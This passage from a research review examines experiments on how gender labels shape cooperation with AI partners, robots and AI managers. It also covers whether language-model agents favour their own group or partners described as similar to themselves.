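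The evidence for homophily towards AI is weaker still. Women cooperated with female AI partners 61 per cent of the time. The averaged baseline for this pairing is about 54 per cent, but adding the effects gives about 60, one point below the observed rate. Bazazi and colleagues report no significant interaction between the participant's gender and an AI partner's gender, yet they write in the discussion that women cooperated more with female partners, "human and AI", than the baseline predicts.

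The article also misprints one of the results for human partners. For women with male partners, it gives a test statistic of −1.96 and a p-value below 0.01, but that statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05.

None of this affects the main finding of Bazazi and colleagues, that people prefer female partners among both humans and machines. The finding also does not depend on participants' opinions of technology. Participants answered a questionnaire about AI after the game, and the weak link between their attitudes and their choices disappeared once the analysis included gender.

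### Robots that ask for money

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Persuasive Robotics*, Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009) tested how a robot's gender affects giving. They placed a humanoid robot in the Museum of Science in Boston. Visitors received five one-dollar bills for taking part, and after a short interaction the robot asked them for a donation. The robot always looked the same, and only its voice indicated its gender, using recordings of either a man or a woman reading almost the same script.

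Men donated more often to the robot with the woman's voice, while women showed little preference. Visitors also tended to rate a robot of the opposite sex as more credible, trustworthy and engaging. This effect was much stronger among men for trust and engagement.

Siegel's (2009) master's thesis, *Persuasive Robotics*, which shares its main title with the paper, reports the average donations of the 49 men and 38 women in this part of the experiment. Men gave the female robot $2.78 and the male robot $1.96, while women gave $2.47 and $2.61. With men and women weighted equally, donations were 34 cents higher for the female voice and 48 cents lower when the robot shared the donor's gender. Most people gave either nothing or all five dollars, so the margin of error on each difference is about a dollar, and neither can be told apart from zero.

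The request resembled a dictator game rather than a social dilemma, and visitors played it with money that they had just received.

The preference also shifted with the situation. Women who approached the robot alone donated more often when it was male, and women with companions donated more often when it was female. In a larger comparison involving 197 visitors, Siegel had the robot offer some a handshake. Without a handshake, visitors gave more to a robot of the opposite sex, and with one they gave more to a robot of their own sex (p = 0.013). This reversal appeared only among visitors who were alone.

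A handshake could plausibly change how people respond to a robot's gender, but these results need repeating before anyone relies on them. Siegel compared donations and several ratings by the robot's gender, the visitor's gender, whether they shook hands and whether the visitor had companions. With so many combinations, some differences will appear by chance. Some groups were also tiny, with only six women rating the male robot's credibility after a handshake.

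Other experiments on matching a machine's gender to the user's have had mixed results. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, lists one study in which people found robots of the opposite gender more credible, and another with weak evidence that people like robots of their own gender more. Young children preferred a robot of their own gender, but older children and adults had no such preference. People solving a Sudoku puzzle preferred to work with a robot of the opposite gender. The review concludes that the best choice depends on the situation and on gender norms, and that researchers have no theory to predict it.

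*Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants talked about health with a computer-generated character. Participants saw a character of their own gender as more similar to them in appearance, but not in attitudes. They liked it no better and spent a smaller share of the time looking at it. This fits theories in which similarity matters because it suggests a like mind, which a shared gender apparently did not do here. But with fewer than 40 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on liking.

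### AI managers

A female label helped a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it hurt a manager in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025). In this experiment, 556 adults in the United States worked online in teams of three. Each team discussed by text chat which of five suspects in a cartoon was the robber and submitted an answer. A manager then picked the team's best player, who received an extra 50 pence.

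The experimenters introduced the manager as either a human or an AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. No manager existed, and the computer picked the winner at random. Participants used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate managers' trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and their own willingness to work with a similar manager again. They answered once before the task, about managers in general, and once after the award.

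Before the award, women rated female managers slightly higher and men rated male managers slightly higher, a sign of favouritism towards their own gender. This pattern did not last after the award. Winners raised their ratings of every kind of manager, but both women and men rated male managers higher. Losers lowered their ratings, and both women and men lowered them most for female AI managers. Losers' ratings differed significantly between managers only among men.

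Women were not more forgiving of female managers, as they would have been if participants favoured their own gender, so this is a partner effect that favours men. Stereotypes can explain why the effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma goes the other way. People expect women to be kind, which is an advantage in a partner, and associate authority with men, which is an advantage in a manager. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* similarly reports that people often prefer a masculine AI for technical or evaluative work. A general liking for women would not explain the difference, because it would have helped female managers too.

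The evidence for a special penalty on female AI managers is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Each of the six kinds of manager had only about 15 winners and 31 losers of each gender. In the main statistical model, Cui and Yasseri compared every group with winners who had a male human manager. Losers with a female AI manager differ from that group in the manager's gender and type as well as in losing the award, so a significant result may mostly reflect disappointment at losing. A better test would compare losers who had a female AI manager with losers who had a male AI manager.

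Cui and Yasseri also asked participants to score their own contribution and their teammates'. Those who thought they had done more than the others and still lost gave the manager even lower ratings, whether it was a human or an AI. Women in this position rated human managers more harshly than AI ones, perhaps because they had expected more of a human.

Giving a manager a low rating cost participants nothing, so the ratings, like the feelings of Fraune's students, do not measure cooperation.

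### Stereotypes and design

In the British experiment, a female AI received 6.5 points more cooperation than one without a gender, and 15 more than a male one. Bazazi and colleagues warn against making AI systems female to gain people's cooperation. They do not think that mistreating a gendered machine is necessarily a serious wrong in itself, but they fear that it could foster harmful habits and worsen discrimination between people. In LMU Munich's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, Jurgis Karpus, one of the experimenters, calls this a dilemma because human-like features can encourage people to cooperate with machines but may also carry over and reinforce people's existing biases about each other.

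The experiment supports the claim that people carry their biases over to machines more strongly than the claim that biases toward machines then affect how people treat each other. Participants had roughly the same expectations of bots as of women and men, but nobody measured whether playing with a female bot changed how they later treated a woman. An experimenter could test this by having one group exploit a female bot for many rounds and another group exploit a bot without a gender, then comparing how the two groups treat female human partners.

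Cui and Yasseri recommend exploring neutral images and wording to remove gender from machines, but users may still assign a gender to them. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people usually saw ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as male, but saw it as female when the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support. If people treat an unlabelled machine as male, leaving out its gender could reduce cooperation. In the British experiment, explicitly stating that the AI had no gender avoided this, since participants cooperated with it 8 points more often than with a male AI.

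## Artificial agents that show or weaken favouritism

The experiments with gendered bots, robot teammates and AI partners measured how people treat machines. Machines can also change how people treat one another, and language models now interact with each other without people. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether machines themselves favour partners who share their group.

### Programs that help the other group

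Igwe and Durrheim (2024), in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, placed simple programs among university students without telling the students. Across two studies, the players were 640 students and 240 programs. Each game had two minimal groups of four, supposedly based on dot estimates. In every round, each player gave one token to any player, including themselves, and everyone saw all the gifts. The receiver gained exactly what the giver lost, so the game was not a social dilemma and measured only whom people chose to help.

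In the first study, the programs always gave their token to a random member of the other group. Igwe and Durrheim hoped that the other group would return this generosity and that the programs' teammates would copy it. As hoped, students gave a smaller share of their tokens to their own group when it contained fewer programs than the other group and so received more gifts from outside. But the programs' teammates did not copy them. They gave the programs fewer tokens than they gave fellow students, and rated them as less fair (3.10 compared with 3.48 out of 5).

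Igwe and Durrheim's explanation is that people treat loyalty to their own group as a norm. A program that broke the norm earned a bad reputation, and its teammates responded by withholding tokens and favouring their own group. They conclude that the programs reinforced favouritism. But the first study had no games without programs, so the teammates may have shown no more favouritism than usual. The gap between the groups could have come entirely from the recipients becoming more generous to outsiders.

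In the second study, the programs now used a statistical model of earlier gifts to predict which outsiders would return a token, and gave to one of those. If there were none, they gave to a teammate, so about 30 per cent of their tokens went to their own team. Favouritism stayed high in the games without programs and fell over the 15 rounds in the games with them. Teammates no longer shunned the programs, and students rated the programs as fairer and more human than the real students.

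Reciprocity again reduced favouritism. When only one group contained programs, favouritism fell mainly in the other group, whose members received the programs' gifts. These students gave about as much to the human outsiders as to the programs, so they were not simply repaying the programs.

Igwe and Durrheim conclude that someone who helps outsiders can weaken favouritism only while keeping a good reputation in their own group. That is plausible, but the new programs, unlike the old ones, gave something to their teammates and also aimed their other gifts at people who were likely to respond. Testing a program that gave a random 30 per cent of its tokens to its own side would show whether reputation was enough. The students also thought they were playing with people, so the experiment does not show whether an openly artificial player could do the same.

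### Language models dividing points

A language-model agent is a program that passes a situation to a language model and carries out the choice the model returns. It usually also has a stored profile and a memory of earlier events. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran 64 such agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each playing a pupil at a boarding school. The agents chose columns from matrices like Tajfel's. Column 7 gave the two recipients equal points, and lower-numbered columns gave the insider more and the outsider less. The three matrices differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

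In one version of the experiment, both groups consisted of agents. In the second, the prompt said that everyone in the other group was human. The table gives the average column chosen when one recipient was an insider and the other an outsider.

| Outsider's loss per point gained by the insider | Other group described as agents | Other group described as humans |
|---|---|---|
| About two points | 4.7 | 6.7 |
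| About one point | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| About half a point | 2.8 | 7.0 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages lay between 6.5 and 7.1. The agents therefore favoured insiders over other agents, but not over humans. They favoured insiders over outside agents even in the first matrix, where column 5 gives the insider 4 points and takes 5 from the outsider, while column 7 gives both nothing. The large shift in the last matrix is harder to interpret, because an agent that was only trying to raise the total would also have avoided the middle. In that matrix, column 7 leaves both recipients with −2, while column 1 gives them 19 and −14, a higher total.

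Wang and colleagues think that the model absorbed group bias from human writing, along with a separate norm of treating people fairly that applies only when the prompt mentions humans. They did not test this against a simpler explanation, that the word "human" makes the task look like a test of fairness. The prompt also told agents that their own outcome depended on what others gave them, so they had the selfish motive that Rabbie found in Tajfel's experiments. But they had the same motive when the other group was human, and showed no favouritism.

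### When giving costs something

Wang and colleagues' agents could not keep any points for themselves. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) compared this kind of task with one in which an agent could keep some or all of ten points. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models, in societies of eight agents split into two groups with arbitrary names. The agents first spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. They then made separate one-off decisions, with or without the group labels and the record of those rounds.

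The table shows favouritism in points out of ten. The label columns give the effect of showing group names to an agent that had no record of earlier rounds. The record columns give the additional effect of providing that record.

| Model | Label, giving is free | Label, giving is costly | Record, giving is free | Record, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
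| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

For most models, the group label mattered a great deal when giving was free. When giving meant a loss to the giver, the label mattered much less and group members' past behaviour mattered more. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided points evenly in both tasks.

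To test how the record affected favouritism, Chen replaced it with scripted ones. When the script showed both groups treating everyone equally, favouritism fell to about zero. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, all 15 OpenAI models favoured the other side too. Even GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to a script in which the groups were polarised. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. In the unscripted rounds, insiders had usually been more generous to the agent than outsiders had, so some of the favouritism may have been repayment. But repayment does not explain why agents also favoured newcomers who had their own group's label and had never dealt with anyone.

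This differs from Igwe and Durrheim's finding that students did not copy the program beside them. Past behaviour also affected how much the models gave. When an insider had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider.

Rewriting the prompt as plain prose reduced the effect of the record on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 points to −0.10. The label by itself had only a small effect under all four wordings Chen tried once giving had a cost.

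### Trust and alliances over 500 turns

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, ran societies of 20 agents for 500 turns, compared with the ten rounds that Chen's agents with a record had seen. Lee used six small open models already trained to follow instructions: Qwen3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral NeMo (12 billion), OLMo 2 (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Falcon 3 (10 billion). On each turn, the simulation paired one agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip or criticise. Each action changed the trust scores, which ran from 0 to 1, by a fixed amount.

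When the prompt hid the partner's group, agents ended with equal trust in both groups. When it showed the group, all six models treated insiders better, and final trust was higher in insiders than in outsiders by between 0.014 (OLMo) and 0.100 (Qwen3). Agents rarely attacked outsiders. They complimented insiders and gave outsiders a neutral reply, so a count of hostile acts would have missed the favouritism. In Falcon's societies, trust in insiders stayed at 0.67, the level with hidden labels, while trust in outsiders fell to 0.62. This is out-group derogation if the baseline is a stranger whose group is unknown, although the agents produced it by withholding kindness.

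Lee calls this homophily, although the simulation chose the partners. Alliance offers are closer to a choice of partner. In a version where each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in ten turns, 10.4 per cent of Falcon's actions towards insiders were alliance offers, compared with 1.7 per cent towards outsiders. Only Qwen3 and Falcon produced networks in which trusting pairs tended to share a group. Limiting cooperation and alliance offers did not significantly increase favouritism in any model.

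Much of the size of these gaps comes from the simulation's rules. A compliment raised the trust of both agents, and the prompt showed each agent its trust scores on later turns. Lee ran the rules without any language model and found that a 10-point difference in how often agents complimented insiders and outsiders grew into a trust gap of 0.12. Cooperating was one friendly action on a list, and no action had a downside for the agent except using up its limited allowance.

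### Imitating human favouritism

A language model can also favour a group because it is playing someone who would. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this deliberately to simulate American partisans in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*. They used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The models generated long life stories in answer to interview questions. The researchers matched the resulting characters to participants in earlier human experiments, then gave the characters the same instructions, along with the year.

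In a simulation of a 2014 dictator game, characters played by the model Mistral Small gave their own party 0.72 units of money more than the rival party, compared with 0.67 for the real participants. For a 2019 experiment, the difference was 2.38 in the simulation and 2.40 for the real participants. The simulated trust games also produced results close to those of real participants.

The same model favoured Democrats when it continued a Democrat's story and Republicans when it continued a Republican's. In the 2014 simulation, the characters gave Democrats only about 0.15 units more than Republicans overall (the partner effect). Nearly all the favouritism came from the match between the character's party and the recipient's, so it isn't evidence that the model itself favours one party. The results also depend on wording. Swapping one dictator experiment's instructions for the other's changed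 the gap by 1.18 units, and changing the year from 2014 to 2019 changed it by 0.40.

A model can be said to have its own favouritism if it favours a group without playing a character, and keeps doing so when the role and wording change. This tendency may still come from human writing, but it would appear in ordinary use, not only when someone asks the model to play a partisan. Wang and colleagues' agents are weak evidence of such favouritism because they were playing schoolchildren, and one explained a lopsided choice as support for a classmate. Chen's agents had only code names, so their behaviour is better evidence of the models' own tendencies.

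A model's family is a group it actually belongs to. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five open model families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). Each group had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude, and its members succeeded or failed together. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote and a message to two others.

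When agents could see model family names, they split into clusters that voted alike and shared a label. The clusters followed the names even when the experimenters had shuffled them, so that an agent running on Qwen might appear as Gemma. Colour labels had the same effect, and without labels the clusters disappeared. The agents were therefore responding to the labels in the prompt, not recognising models from their own family. They may have used the label as a cue for whose vote to follow, without anything like loyalty. If so, it was a poor cue, because visible family names cut the success rate from 96 to 81 per cent.

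### A partner that decides alike

Early evidence on how models treat a partner described as a copy of themselves is inconsistent. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in a 20-round public goods game. They told each model that it was playing with either "another AI agent" or itself, but its partner was always a different model.

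When the instructions asked both players to put the common good first, models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less (out of ten) to a supposed copy. When the instructions asked both to be selfish, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons, the differences in these pairings shrank to less than 0.7 points and varied in direction. Naming the partner revealed its identity as well as its similarity. To isolate the effect of similarity, the experimenters would have had to name every model to every other one, as with the nurses and teachers.

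In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models each played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner. The prompt stated how similar the partner's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0 to 100 per cent. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, 70 per cent of the time, and then went back to defecting. The cooperation rates are rough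 because each decision was sampled only ten times.

The pattern resembles Fischer's theory, in which cooperating is the better choice with these payoffs when p, the chance that the partner makes the same choice, is above 75 per cent. Kundu and colleagues propose a different rule, because the models usually treated a partner who did not match them as one who would defect whatever they chose. Cooperating is then worth 2 × p points on average and defecting 1, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

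The two rules' thresholds differ more when the rewards for cooperation are larger. Kundu and colleagues added 3 points, and in another version 7, to a player's payoff whenever the partner cooperated. These additions lower Fischer's threshold only to 60 and 56 per cent, respectively, but lower Kundu and colleagues' threshold to 20 and about 11 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent, which fits Kundu and colleagues' rule but not Fischer's.

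The models did not seem to be acting out of loyalty to a group. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own points and hardly ever about the joint total. As similarity rose, they increasingly reasoned that a like-minded partner would reach the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner's choice as fixed, as the causal objection to Fischer does. However, the prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so the experiment could not show whether they would help a similar partner out of concern for it.

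Some models also cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the score, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent. This resembles the coin-toss experiments with people.

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for five models from their answers to existing tests and had the models play each other. When the scores came from moral dilemmas or a personality test, the models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. When the scores came from a very hard academic exam, on which the models' answers often differed, they defected almost every time.
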